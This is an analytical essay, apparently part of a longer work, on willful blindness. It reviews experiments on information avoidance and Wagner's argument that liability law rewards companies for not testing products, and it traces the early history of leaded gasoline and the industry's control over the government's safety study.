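The largest summary of this research is a meta-analysis by Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues (2023). *Ignorance by Choice* pools 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in earlier studies, covering 56 treatment effects. It found that 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have had. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could choose whether to get the information than when they received it automatically. Vu's summary for the SPSP, a society of social psychologists, gives the two levels as 39% and 55%. The drop is less than half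 as large as in the original experiment, where the share fell from 74% to 37%.

These figures don't show why people avoided the information. Some may have wanted an excuse to be selfish, which is called excuse-seeking, while others may have been distracted, confused or in a hurry. Vu and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by studying the people who chose to see the information. If distraction, confusion or haste were the only causes of avoidance, it would be unrelated to generosity, and these people would be about as generous as those who received the information automatically. They were 7 percentage points more likely to choose the generous option.

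By a rough calculation from these averages, nearly half of the avoiders would have been generous had they known the amounts. Of every 100 people, 55 would give if someone told them the amounts. When people can choose whether to look, 60 look, and about 62% of those, or 37 people, give if interests conflict. The other 18 who would have given must be among the 40 who did not look. The exact share is uncertain because the calculation mixes averages from different studies and assumes that people act the same way whether they asked for the information or received it without asking. But the result suggests that a manager who sends no sample might well have destroyed the batch had she known.

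The comparison may not prove excuse-seeking, because the same result could occur even if nobody in these experiments wanted an excuse. Selfish people might skip the click because the answer would not change what they did, and some generous people might skip it because they were in a hurry. Giving would then fall, and the people who looked would be more generous than average, as Vu and colleagues found. Their test does rule out the idea that avoidance is only distraction and confusion.

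### How not looking protects a person's self-image

Deciders in Larson and Capra's experiment probably wanted an excuse so that they could think well of themselves, since nobody else could ever find out what they had done. Zachary Grossman and Joël van der Weele formalized this idea in a 2017 model. They assume that people are not sure how generous they are and infer it from their own behavior, much as a stranger would. A person who likes to think of herself as generous therefore cares what her choices would reveal.

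An example with invented numbers shows why this can lead to ignorance. Suppose a decider values the recipient's extra $4 at 80 cents, which is not enough to make her give up $1. But if she knowingly left the recipient with $1, she would have to think of herself as selfish, and she would pay 50 cents to avoid that. In the open version of the game she chooses the equal split, because 80 cents and 50 cents add up to more than $1.

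In the hidden version, looking changes what she does only when interests conflict, which is half the time. If she looks and then chooses generously, she gives up 50 cents on average and gets satisfaction worth 40 cents, so she loses 10 cents overall. If she takes the $6 without looking, she may think a little less of herself, but she prefers not to look as long as avoiding that is worth less than 10 cents to her.

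Her opinion of herself falls only a little because the people who don't look include hurried people and people who would have been generous had they known. Not looking is thus much weaker evidence of selfishness than knowingly leaving someone with $1. Vu and Molho similarly describe Grossman and van der Weele's result as showing that ignorance can be the best strategy even though it slightly harms a person's self-image, because she can still claim, truthfully in this example, that she would have acted well with full information.

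If people use ignorance as an excuse, some should be willing to pay to stay ignorant, and people should be more curious when knowing would not oblige them to do anything. Grossman and Hua cite experiments that found both. Some people stayed ignorant even when it cost them money, and people readily looked when ignorance no longer excused selfishness.

The model also implies that ignorance is most useful to people with a conscience, because someone who feels no discomfort about harming others has no need to avoid the facts. In the 20-country study, people more prone to guilt were more generous in every version of the game, but their generosity also fell more when they could stay ignorant. A manager's reputation for decency is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that she would have sent the sample.

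### When the answer cannot hurt the decider

Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested whether people look when they have nothing to lose by knowing. In addition to the usual game, they ran a version with the same options, hidden amounts and opportunity to look, but the decider's payment went to a different participant. She gained nothing from either option and so had no selfish choice to excuse. Anyone who still did not look must therefore have had a reason other than protecting her self-image.

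Many people still did not look. Exley and Kessler found that some people in the usual game avoid information to protect their self-image, but that this explains less than half as much avoidance as researchers might infer from the standard comparison. That comparison subtracts the share of people who are selfish when they know everything from the share who avoid the information. In the original experiment it gives 44% minus 26%, or 18 points. If Exley and Kessler's estimate applied there, fewer than 9 of every 100 deciders would have avoided the information for that reason. The others who avoided it may have been lazy, inattentive or confused, or may not have wanted to weigh one person's interests against another's.

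The finding rests on six studies with 6,421 participants. In most of them, online workers chose between amounts of 60 cents or less, so they may have hurried. Exley and Kessler report that the result also held when they multiplied the amounts by ten, and they ran one of the studies in person with undergraduates.

People may be less attentive when their own money is not involved. If so, some of the avoidance in the version with no personal gain would come from boredom that the usual game doesn't produce, and Exley and Kessler would be underestimating the role of self-image. They report similar results with an alternative control condition, which weakens this objection. On balance, their approach is better than the older comparison because it shows directly what people do when they have no personal gain at stake.

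The way experimenters present the choice also affects how many people stay ignorant. In an experiment by Grossman, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to ask for ignorance than when they had to ask for information. When they had to choose one or the other without a default, the share was in between. In a later experiment by Grossman and colleagues, fewer people stayed ignorant when the question of whether to look appeared on its own screen, separate from the choice about money. Grossman's earlier comparison of one screen with two had not shown this difference.

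These findings fit both laziness and the wish for an excuse. A lazy person accepts the default, and so does a person who wants an excuse, because asking not to know looks worse than not asking. An investigator can still learn something from how information normally reached a manager. If she received laboratory results automatically and had them stopped, laziness is an unlikely explanation, because stopping them took effort. If she had to request each test, laziness could easily explain a missing one, because many people in the experiments failed to look even when they had nothing to gain from ignorance.

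### Shared responsibility and groupthink

Most of these experiments involve one person deciding alone, whereas insiders usually work with others. *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes a version that Dana, Weber and Kuang also ran with two deciders. The recipient received the low amount only if both deciders chose the selfish option. Each was much more likely to be selfish than a person deciding alone. Neither had to feel solely responsible for the outcome, since the other could have prevented it.

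Delegating a decision can have a similar effect. In experiments published in 2010 by John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber, participants could either divide money with a recipient themselves or hire an agent to do it. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, often close to nothing. An executive who leaves the methods to her subordinates is in a similar position to the participants who hired agents.

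Roland Bénabou's 2013 paper *Groupthink* explains how denial could spread through a whole organization even if nobody pressures anyone to conform. His model has several steps:

1. People in a group depend on each other's decisions. Employees who own company stock, for instance, will lose money if their colleagues keep selling a dangerous product.
2. Bad news arrives, and each person either accepts it or finds a way to deny it.
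3. People who accept the news dread the loss before it happens. People who deny it feel better for a while, but make worse decisions because they are acting on a false belief.
4. Colleagues in denial carry on as before, which makes the eventual loss larger. The news is then more painful to accept, so each person has more reason to deny it.

Suppose an employee learns that her company's product is probably dangerous. If her colleagues accept this, they will withdraw the product, and she will lose $20,000. If they deny it, they will keep selling it, and lawsuits will cost her $100,000. She cannot change the outcome on her own. Dreading a loss is half as bad for her as the loss itself. Denial would spare her the dread but cost her $20,000 in bad decisions, such as keeping stock she should have sold.

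| | Colleagues accept the news | Colleagues deny the news |
|---|---|---|
| Her eventual loss | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Her dread if she accepts the news | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of her bad decisions if she denies it | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Her better choice | Accept it | Deny it |

An insider's colleagues also choose whether to face evidence of harm or deny it, and whatever most of them do tends to continue. Two companies could receive the same evidence, and one could face it while the other denied it. Widespread confidence inside a company is therefore poor evidence that the facts were reassuring.

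Bénabou also shows that denial limits itself when it helps other people. If a team is too optimistic about a project that is still worth doing, its members may work harder, which makes the bad news less bad for everyone and easier to accept. He derives a parallel result for avoiding information altogether, which spreads when it increases the risks that others bear. In a hierarchy, both realism and denial spread downward from the leaders, because a subordinate's future depends heavily on her boss's decisions, while the boss depends much less on any one subordinate. An investigator who finds that a whole department believed something convenient should therefore ask what its leaders believed and when they began to believe it.

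The model shows how denial could spread, but not how often it does. It also applies only when a colleague's denial harms others in the group. If the harm falls entirely on customers and never comes back to the company through lawsuits or lost sales, employees have nothing to fear for themselves. They may still avoid the truth to spare their consciences, as deciders in the money game seem to do. Spiekermann makes the simpler point that people find biased beliefs much easier to keep when all their peers share them.

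Groupthink also makes willful blindness harder to prove, because an employee who has managed to deny the news sincerely holds a motivated belief. An investigator will do better to look for people who avoided confirming the news before they came to deny it.

### Can students and online workers tell us about executives?

None of the experiments on the money game described here tested managers making decisions about their own company's product. The participants were mostly students, online workers and members of the public. A decider who stayed ignorant gained $1, or 10 cents in most of Exley and Kessler's studies, while an executive may have a career and a large amount of stock to protect. That gives executives a stronger reason to avoid information, but the harm could also be much greater and could end in a lawsuit or a criminal trial, which gives them a stronger reason to look. It is unclear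 from the experiments which reason matters more. But some people avoided information for a gain of $1, so avoidance is plausible even when an insider does not have a large bonus at stake.

Insiders can also use ignorance to avoid blame from others, a motive that the experiments deliberately exclude. Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know* explains that in the studies behind the 2023 meta-analysis, the members of a pair never interacted, and the researchers could not tell who had made which choice. An insider may have to answer to colleagues, regulators and jurors, and people generally blame her less if she did not know, so she has a reason to stay ignorant even if her own conscience doesn't trouble her. A prosecutor might infer this motive from a remark such as "don't put that in an email," but the game with hidden amounts was not designed to measure it.

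Being watched does not reliably change behavior. Grossman and Hua report that people sometimes avoid information even when a third person may reveal it to them anyway. In one such experiment, which Grossman and colleagues registered in the AEA RCT Registry, a third participant could overrule the decider's choice not to know. In the 20-country study, publishing participants' decisions online under pseudonyms made almost no difference to how much they gave, but this is much weaker exposure than testifying in court.

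Another difference is how strongly people suspect harm. Deciders in the game know there is a 50% chance that their interests conflict with the recipient's. If a "high probability" means more than 50%, as Simons thinks, none of them would count as willfully blind, even if they opened a folder marked "do not reveal." Ignorance is a worse excuse when harm is more likely, and Grossman and Hua's review suggests that people use it less in those cases. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people avoid investigating mild or moderate suspicions than that they avoid confirming something they think is almost certainly true.

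Most deciders also choose only once, a limitation of the meta-analysis that Big Think points out. An insider may have the same opportunity to look every month for ten years, and each new complaint should make her more suspicious. Laziness or distraction can explain one missed opportunity much more easily than a hundred. But someone who has shipped a hundred untested batches has more to lose by testing the next one, because a bad result would also raise questions about the earlier ones.

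Laziness is probably also less common among professionals because finding out about risks is part of their job. An online worker who earns a few cents has little reason to read the instructions carefully, and nobody has told a student in an experiment to find out what happens to the recipient. A quality manager knows what a salmonella test is for, and her employer pays her to order it. If Exley and Kessler are right that much of the avoidance in the game comes from laziness, inattention and confusion, professionals might avoid information less often overall, but a larger share of their avoidance would be deliberate. This is a guess, since busy executives also overlook things.

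Professionals may also have more of their self-image at stake. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews economic research on how people protect their beliefs about their traits, values, goals and social ties. A scientist who has spent twenty years developing a drug may have to admit that her life's work has hurt people. Even if she owns no stock in the company, that is much harder than admitting to one selfish choice, which is the most that a decider who takes the $6 has to admit.

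An expert witness would therefore be wrong to tell a jury that 40% of managers in the defendant's position would have avoided the test. That figure varies widely even among experiments that look nearly identical, and much of the avoidance may have nothing to do with hiding from the truth. A jury can instead use Exley and Kessler's comparison. An investigator can look for a similar comparison in a company's records, for instance by checking whether the manager tested competitors' jars more readily than her own.

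## When a company is better off not testing its product

People in the money experiments avoided information partly to keep a good opinion of themselves. A company can have a reason to avoid it even if nobody who works there would feel any guilt, because it may expect to earn more by not knowing whether its product is harmful than by finding out.

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued since the 1990s that American law often leaves companies better off not testing their products. Her *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) covers chemicals, drugs and other products whose harm appears long after exposure, and *Commons Ignorance* (2004) extends the argument to pollution. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2023), she adds that controlling the science is sometimes cheaper for a corporation than giving up a profitable activity that harms people.

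### Who has to produce the evidence

Someone who sues the maker of a toxic product must show that the product more likely than not caused her illness, so courts expect her to bring scientific research showing that it can cause illnesses like hers. Wagner describes a case in which a child died of a blood disease after a city sprayed a pesticide called Pratt 505K to kill mosquitoes. The defense lawyers kept demanding studies showing that people exposed to Pratt 505K got the disease more often. The parents could not realistically have produced any, and they lost.

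Sometimes no study could settle whether a product is safe. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would have to raise six million animals. Other questions stay open only because nobody has paid for a fairly ordinary test. Wagner objects that courts make the victim bear the consequences in both situations. Governments fill few of the gaps. By 1987 the U.S. government had tested only 308 of the 594 substances its own agencies had nominated for cancer studies in animals, and each study took about six to eight years. The legal scholar Alexandra Lahav argues in *The Knowledge Remedy* that plaintiffs can't afford the necessary studies and that defendants often gain by not doing them.

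The maker is usually in the best position to do the research because it knows what the product contains, which may be a trade secret, and receives the complaints. But testing has limited benefits for the company. Some courts excuse a company that tested as thoroughly as the science of the time allowed, but others do not, and the plaintiff usually chooses where to sue. The company loses this defense if a judge or jury decides that its testing fell slightly short, and the plaintiff can still use any bad results against it. Competitors who sell the same chemical also benefit from a good result without paying for the research.

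A bad result gives plaintiffs evidence they lacked. If the company keeps selling the product, they can also argue that it acted recklessly and ask for punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. A company that never tests has no adverse results to report to regulators, who often require such reports and may respond by demanding more tests or restricting sales.

### A worked example

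Suppose a product will earn a company $100 million but has a 20% chance of being harmful, in which case it will do $300 million of damage. A $2 million test would show whether it is harmful. If the company doesn't run the test, victims of a harmful product have only a 10% chance of proving their case and recovering the $300 million.

If the company sells the product without testing it, the expected damage is 20% of $300 million, or $60 million. The company expects to pay a tenth of that, $6 million, and keeps $94 million of the $100 million it earns. If it tests the product and withdraws it when the result is bad, it earns the $100 million 80% of the time and pays $2 million for the test, which leaves $78 million on average.

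| | Company expects | Society expects |
|---|---|---|
| Sell without testing | $94 million | $40 million |
| Test, and withdraw the product if it is harmful | $78 million | $78 million |

The figures for society assume that the product is worth $100 million to everyone combined, and count all the damage, whoever pays for it. Society gains $38 million from the test, while the company loses $16 million. The company gives up $20 million in expected earnings and pays $2 million for the test, but saves only $6 million in damages. Even a free test would leave it $14 million worse off, so the price of the test is a poor explanation for skipping it.

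A company that intends to sell the product whatever the result gains nothing from testing it. If it hid a bad report so well that victims still won only 10% of the time, it would expect $92 million minus the cost of the test, compared with the full $92 million if it hadn't tested. A company that already has a bad report earns nothing by withdrawing the product, but selling it is profitable as long as victims have less than a one-in-three chance of winning. The same financial motive may therefore lead one company to avoid a test and another to conceal the result of a test it ran.

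Now suppose that the company can repair a harmful product before anyone is hurt. Testing then yields $98 million minus 20% of the cost of the repair, so it beats the $94 million from not testing only if the repair costs less than $20 million. That limit depends on how often victims win:

| Victims' chance of winning without a test | Testing pays if the remedy costs less than |
|---|---|
| 5% | $5 million |
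| 10% | $20 million |
| 20% | $50 million |
| 30% | $80 million |
| 40% | $110 million |

Withdrawing the product costs $100 million in lost earnings. If withdrawal is the only remedy, testing pays once victims win more than about 37% of the time. A penalty for failing to test would also make testing pay if it cost the company more than $16 million. If the company paid the penalty only when the product turned out to be harmful, the penalty would have to exceed $80 million, because the product has a one-in-five chance of being harmful.

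The example implies that companies will avoid testing most often when the harm is hard to trace and the remedy is expensive. A maker of car brakes has little to gain from ignorance, because brakes fail in front of witnesses and a better part may be cheap. A company has more to gain if its only product might cause a common cancer twenty years later. Wagner likewise expects her argument to be weaker for injuries that appear immediately and for rare diseases that doctors can trace to one substance.

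Not every untested product fits this account. If the chance of harm were below 1%, society would also do better without the test, because its expected benefit would be less than its $2 million cost. Tests can also be wrong. If this one wrongly flagged one safe product in ten as harmful, testing would yield only $70 million, for the company and for society. That is still far more than the $40 million society gets without the test, but the loss from false alarms means that a company's fear of a misleading result can be sincere.

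### What economists add

Wagner reports that the economist Steven Shavell, in a 1992 article on incentives to learn about risk, concluded that a company will learn too little if courts judge its conduct by what it actually knew and not by what it should have known. The company may then choose not to learn about a risk "no matter how cheaply it can be done." Under this rule, the company in the example would never pay anything if it didn't test its product, so it would keep the whole $100 million.

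Shavell also concluded that companies would seek the right amount of information under strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. In the example, if victims always won, the company would expect $40 million without the test and $78 million with it, the same as society. Wagner objects that victims must still prove that the product harmed them, and that Shavell assumed they could get this evidence from someone other than the company. Her objection seems right for the products she has in mind. Pratt 505K's defenders won by attacking the evidence of causation, which victims would still need under strict liability.

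Delay further weakens the incentive to test. Suppose the harm takes 20 years to appear and the company discounts future costs at 7% a year. A $300 million judgment then costs about $78 million in today's money. Even if victims always won, the company would expect to make $84 million without the test and $78 million with it, provided that damages did not grow in the meantime. The managers deciding whether to test may care even less about the distant cost, since they will probably have changed jobs by then.

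Bankruptcy also limits what a company can lose. If the company could pay only half of any judgment, victims would have to win about 73% of the time for testing and withdrawing the product to be the better choice.

Laws that force companies to publish their test results can discourage testing. In a 2012 article on mandatory and voluntary disclosure, A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell modeled companies that could investigate a product's risks before selling it. Mandatory disclosure helps consumers by showing them whatever a company has found, but a company investigates more if it can keep quiet about bad results. Voluntary disclosure is therefore better only when the extra research is worth more than the lost openness. Under strict liability the tradeoff disappears, because a company that pays for all the harm its product causes gains nothing by staying quiet.

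### When an employee writes a warning down

The example so far assumes that nothing in the company's files helps the victims. But in a lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant internal documents, a stage called discovery. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2023 post that a written warning can make a company much more cautious for this reason. He called this the "6D effect," for "duty to due diligence from discoverable documentation of dangers." Once an employee has emailed her manager about a risk, the company can no longer plausibly claim that nobody thought of it, and a jury is more likely to hold it liable if it did nothing.

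Suppose such an email would raise the victims' chance of winning from 10% to 50%. Selling without a test would then yield only $70 million, so the company would do better to test, even though the product and the cost of the test are the same as before.

But managers who understand this have a reason to stop employees from writing warnings. The company expects $94 million without the email and at most $78 million with it. A 1987 *Wall Street Journal* article that Wagner cites reported that companies were paying more attention to destroying files, and that teaching which documents "never to create in the first place" was just as important. A company can also involve its lawyers in what researchers write, as in the dispute over Meta's research on young users.

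The 6D effect probably produces caution if an engineer sends an unexpected warning, which changes the company's choices, and silence if the company has already trained her not to put concerns in writing. After such training, there may be no warning for anyone to discover. The training itself may leave traces, though, and an instruction not to write about a particular hazard suggests that someone already suspected it.

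The jump from 10% to 50% is also optimistic when the harm is hard to trace. An email that says "we should check whether this causes cancer" shows that an employee was worried, but it doesn't show the product caused anyone's cancer. Such an email is most useful to victims who can already prove causation and need to show that the company was careless or worse. It can also help prove willful blindness.

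### The duty to test

Companies have a legal duty to test their products. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a case about asbestos, the federal appeals court for Texas and neighboring states wrote that "a manufacturer has a duty to test and inspect his product." How much testing the duty requires depends on how dangerous the product might be. The duty also covers inadequate tests, including those designed to miss dangers. A commentator who studied a 1969 decision on the subject found that a company could breach the duty by, for example, sampling too few items or testing them under conditions unlike those in which customers use them.

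A victim who proves that a company never tested its product must still prove that the product made her ill, and the missing test may have been the only way to prove it. In the example, the duty to test would change nothing if victims still won only 10% of the time. The duty works better where the cause of an injury is obvious, because the victim then only has to show that a proper test would have revealed the defect.

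Jurors sometimes hold a company liable for its conduct even when the evidence that its product caused harm is weak. Merrell Dow sold Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, after very little testing for long-term safety. In the 1991 *Havner* case, a Texas jury awarded a family $3.75 million in compensation and $30 million in punitive damages, although the evidence that the drug caused birth defects was weak. The judge cut the punitive damages to $15 million. Jurors later told researchers that they had spent more time on the company's scientific misconduct than on any other evidence. In mock trials, juries were more likely to side with the plaintiff when they heard about the company's negligence as well as the evidence about causation.

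Large punitive awards could make testing worthwhile even if victims rarely won. If victims in the example had a 10% chance of winning, testing would be worthwhile if they received more than $1.1 billion when they won, or about 3.7 times the damage. The reduced award in *Havner* was five times the compensation, but in 1997 the Texas Supreme Court threw out the whole award because the evidence of causation was insufficient.

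Juries are also an imprecise remedy. Scientists had begun to agree that Bendectin was at most a weak cause of birth defects, so the jury may have punished a company for failing to test a product that did little or no harm. Companies may conclude from such verdicts that they should test more, or that juries are unpredictable and any document about risk is dangerous. Wagner's account suggests both conclusions are reasonable.

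### Reputation, insurance and early warning

A company might test its products to protect its reputation, which works well when customers can tell who harmed them. This incentive is weak for a disease that appears decades later and has many possible causes, because customers never learn which product to blame. Wagner adds that customers mostly assume products are safe and can't easily compare companies' safety claims. Advertising that a shampoo did not cause cancer in rats might even put them off.

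Some companies claim to test beyond what the law requires. In 1981 the head of the chemical company Monsanto said that regulators were irrelevant to the need for its testing programs. Yet in 1993 Wagner found the company objecting to a federal rule that required screening tests on several of its chemicals, estimated to cost $200,000 to $328,000 per chemical. The objection suggests that Monsanto had not already done the tests, though it doesn't prove that the company would have skipped them without the rule.

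Insurance would not give the company in the example enough reason to test, because an insurer pays only what victims recover. The insurer's expected cost is $6 million, so even if testing removed the entire risk, the insurer could cut its premium by only about that much, which is less than the $22 million that testing costs the company in lost sales and laboratory fees. An insurer that could not survive a $300 million claim might be stricter, but it might also refuse to cover the product. A company may also have no insurer to demand tests, since Alan Schwartz's 1985 model predicts that a company will not buy insurance against accidents that are likely to be six or more years away.

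The most convincing argument for testing is that it can find a fault early. Wagner reports that more than 70% of the time spent developing a chemical product comes after the company has settled the design but before it starts selling. A company that tests before this stage can still change the formula cheaply. In the example, if a repair costs $10 million at the design stage, testing is worth $96 million, which is $2 million more than ignorance. If the same repair costs $60 million after the factory is running, testing is worth $86 million, which is $8 million less than ignorance. Companies acting in their own interest should therefore do more research before a product goes on sale than after, and they should be more tempted to avoid answers once customers are using it.

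The Dalkon Shield, a birth control device that A.H. Robins sold in the early 1970s, shows how expensive it can be to discover a risk late. Robins knew it had little evidence that the device was safe in the long term. The device's string could carry bacteria into the uterus, and tens of thousands of women suffered serious injuries. According to the plaintiffs' lawyers, recalling the device in 1974 would have cost about $50 million. By 1985 Robins had spent nearly $500 million on settlements and legal bills, and it filed for bankruptcy.

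These figures come from the company's opponents, who knew the outcome, and they don't show that the same choice would have looked foolish in 1974. But they show that staying ignorant is a gamble. The company in the example knows that victims have a 10% chance of winning, but real companies have to guess, and managers who want to keep selling may guess too low. So some companies probably avoid tests that would have made them money.

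### How well the evidence fits

The broadest evidence for Wagner's account is how little companies had tested. In 1984 the National Research Council, a scientific body that advises the U.S. government, estimated how much anyone knew about the toxicity of different groups of chemicals:

| Type of chemical | Share with no toxicity information |
|---|---|
| Drugs and their other ingredients | 25% |
| Pesticides and their other ingredients | 38% |
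| Food additives | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 56% |
| Other chemicals on the market | 76% to 82%, depending on production volume |

The law required makers of drugs, pesticides and food additives to test them before sale, and these products had the most data. This suggests that companies could have tested other chemicals too, but mostly didn't unless they had to. These figures are old, and Congress strengthened the government's power to order tests in 2016.

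A company may leave a product untested for reasons other than fear of the results. Testing a chemical for cancer cost $2 million to $4 million in the mid-1990s, and the results would also have benefited the company's competitors. George Eads and Peter Reuter, who studied nine companies, suggest that managers may wrongly assume somebody else has checked a product's safety, because different departments handle different stages of its design. An investigator who finds no test should ask whether anyone decided against one.

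Wagner tested her theory on 43 chemicals. She measured investment in new uses by how often patents mentioned each chemical, and found almost no correlation (0.09) with the number of long-term animal studies. Companies were evidently not doing more safety research on the chemicals they were developing most actively. She also found a very strong correlation (0.94) between the number of studies of people exposed to each chemical and the number of published court opinions about harm from it, which she takes as evidence that research encourages lawsuits.

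The second result is weaker than it looks. Lawsuits can also prompt research, as when a surge of filings over Bendectin drew scientists and funding to the question. Widespread exposure could produce both more studies and more lawsuits. Researchers at universities and research institutes, not manufacturers, wrote 95% of the studies of people for which Wagner could find an address. The number of long-term animal studies, which a company could run in its own laboratory before selling anything, had no apparent relationship with the number of court cases, which Wagner called puzzling. The 43 chemicals were not a random sample either, and she acknowledged that nobody could yet prove that liability rules cause companies to avoid learning about hazards.

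In a 1988 survey of 250 companies, only 19% had made products safer in anticipation of liability, and 13% had redesigned them. This could mean either that companies ignore liability or that they have found reliable ways to escape it.

Individual cases come closer to showing that a company chose not to test. Between 1975 and 1980, Johnson & Johnson received about 150 serious complaints about its tampons. When a customer cooperated, the company checked whether the tampons left in her box met its manufacturing specifications. It still had not studied whether tampons were connected with vaginal infections when a case came to trial. In 1980 the federal Centers for Disease Control investigated an outbreak of toxic shock syndrome, which killed about one in ten of the women who had it. The agency's second study took three to four weeks to link the illness to bacteria that thrived when some women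 used tampons.

The company's checks could not have found this, because a tampon could meet every specification and still help the bacteria grow. The checks seem to have tested the wrong thing. It is less clear that the company could have found the answer as quickly before the outbreak, when there were far fewer cases to compare. It is also unclear from these facts whether anyone chose the narrow check because it was safe or because the complaints department always checked specifications.

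Wagner also describes situations in which companies do pay for research, and these are better evidence about motive. Research on breast implants and Bendectin peaked after juries had ruled against the manufacturers, who by then stood to gain from favorable results. The Environmental Protection Agency often assumes that even the smallest dose of a cancer-causing chemical carries some risk, and industry groups have funded much research on whether small doses are safe. In the worked example, if regulators banned every untested product, the company would earn nothing without the test and expect to earn $78 million with it.

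A company that starts paying for studies only when its ignorance becomes expensive could probably have paid for them earlier. The delay may also be innocent, since managers may not take a hazard seriously until there is a lawsuit. An investigator can tell whether the delay was deliberate by looking for earlier complaints and rejected proposals to run the same study.

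## Leaded gasoline: how an industry left the question of harm unstudied

The makers of leaded gasoline had the incentives that Wagner describes, because their product was very profitable and any harm it did would be slow and hard to trace. Historians have found many of the letters and contracts in which these companies, their consultants and government officials discussed whether to study that harm. Read in order, these documents show who suspected what, who could have checked, and when the companies moved from lacking evidence to disputing it.

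The additive was tetraethyl lead, which stops an engine from "knocking," or burning its fuel too early. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, estimates that Americans burned more than 6 million tons of lead in gasoline between 1926 and 1985. Lead damages children's brains even at exposures that cause no obvious symptoms, according to *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a European Environment Agency chapter by Needleman and Gee.

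Most writers on this history are critics of the industry, and Herbert Needleman was a party to the dispute. His research linked lead to lower intelligence in children, and in 1982 a scientist working with the lead industries accused him of manipulating his data, a charge that science advisers to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) eventually dismissed. The accounts also draw on one another. Nriagu relies heavily on articles by Alan Loeb, and Needleman and Gee thank the historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz and include a panel by the historian William Kovarik. When these authors agree, they may be repeating one source. Their accounts are most reliable where they quote letters, contracts and transcripts.

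### Warnings before the first sale

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors (GM) found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead stopped a gallon of gasoline from knocking, for about a penny. According to Kovarik's *Ethyl* (2005), Midgley later calculated that GM could capture a fifth of the gasoline market and earn about $36 million a year.

Scientists warned about the additive before it went on sale. *A 'Gift of God'?*, a 1985 article by Rosner and Markowitz based largely on government archives, describes a letter that the chemist William Mansfield Clark sent to the U.S. Public Health Service in October 1922. Clark called the additive "a serious menace to the public health," reported that making it had already caused several serious cases of lead poisoning, and predicted that lead dust would hang low over busy streets.

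An assistant surgeon general wanted experiments on the additive. The director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. He recommended relying on the industry for data. The director, a government official with no product to sell, is the first person on record as declining to test the additive.

In December the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked the industrialist Pierre du Pont whether anyone had considered the effects on public health. Midgley replied that the question had received "very serious consideration" although "no actual experimental data has been taken." He was still confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect. Leaded gasoline went on sale about a month later.

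Needleman and Gee describe this as mistaking "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm." A lack of evidence is reassuring only if somebody has looked for the harm with a method that could have found it, and by Midgley's own account nobody had.

### The industry's terms for the government's study

GM realized that outsiders would distrust a private study, so in September 1923 it arranged for the U.S. Bureau of Mines to do one. GM supplied the money, and the Bureau supplied the laboratory and the government's authority. The companies then gained more control over the results with each new agreement:

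- In September 1923 GM asked the Bureau not to issue its usual press and progress reports, because newspapers might print "scare headlines" before the facts were in.
- By June 1924 the Bureau had to submit all manuscripts to the company for "comment and criticism" before publishing them.
- In August 1924 the Ethyl Corporation, the companies' new joint venture, asked for "comment, criticism, and approval." The Bureau agreed.

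The first two terms have reasonable explanations, since early results can mislead and a sponsor may catch factual errors. The right of approval is harder to excuse, because it let Ethyl block publication of any government result that the company disliked. Ethyl seems never to have needed it, since the published findings were favorable.

In July 1924, more than three months before the Bureau published anything, a GM research director told the American Medical Association that the Bureau's study would show no danger of lead poisoning from exhaust, even after prolonged exposure.

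Bureau officials also used the trade name "ethyl" instead of "lead" in their letters to each other. When the Bureau's chief chemist questioned this, a superintendent explained that if news leaked, "it would not be so bad if the word 'lead' were omitted." This is good evidence that officials wanted to avoid alarming the public, but it doesn't show that anyone expected the study to find harm.

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had already refused GM's offer to study the additive because he wanted more freedom than the offer allowed. Investigators should look for researchers who turned down a study, since they can often explain what was wrong with its terms.

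### The poisonings

While the Bureau was exposing animals to exhaust, the undiluted additive was killing the workers who made it. Midgley himself had taken a long vacation in Florida to recover from lead poisoning. From September 1923, workers died at GM's site in Dayton, Ohio, and at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey. In late October 1924, five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in Bayway, New Jersey, died within days, and 35 others had severe symptoms, including tremors and hallucinations. Needleman counts 13 to 15 deaths across the three sites, while Kovarik's figures add up to 19.

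A supervisor at Bayway suggested that the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard." Midgley blamed workers for ignoring instructions and washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters. Yet DuPont engineers had visited the plant that September and found its precautions "grossly inadequate," according to a confidential 1936 DuPont history that Kovarik quotes. The companies cannot claim they were unaware of the danger to workers.

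Knowing that the concentrated liquid was deadly gave the companies good reason to check whether traces of lead in exhaust would harm people on the street, even though it didn't prove that they would. The question about suspicion requires only a good reason to check.

The day after the fifth Bayway worker died, the Bureau released preliminary findings that judged the danger of lead accumulating in the streets "seemingly remote." Critics said it had used too few animals for too short a time. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and a leading authority on lead, pointed out that the researchers had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up. The main worry was dust that would accumulate for years, so the study, like the peanut butter manager's test of a jar filled before the rain, left out the conditions that caused concern. It is unclear whether anyone chose those conditions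 to get a reassuring result. New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned leaded gasoline anyway.

### The 1925 conference and the Kehoe rule

Cumming called a conference in Washington on May 20, 1925, and the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records the discussion. Industry speakers argued that leaded gasoline was essential to progress, that every advance carries some risk, and that careless workers had caused their own poisoning. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God."

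Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded gasoline would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. Hamilton said a company might control conditions inside a factory, but asked how anyone could control them across the whole country.

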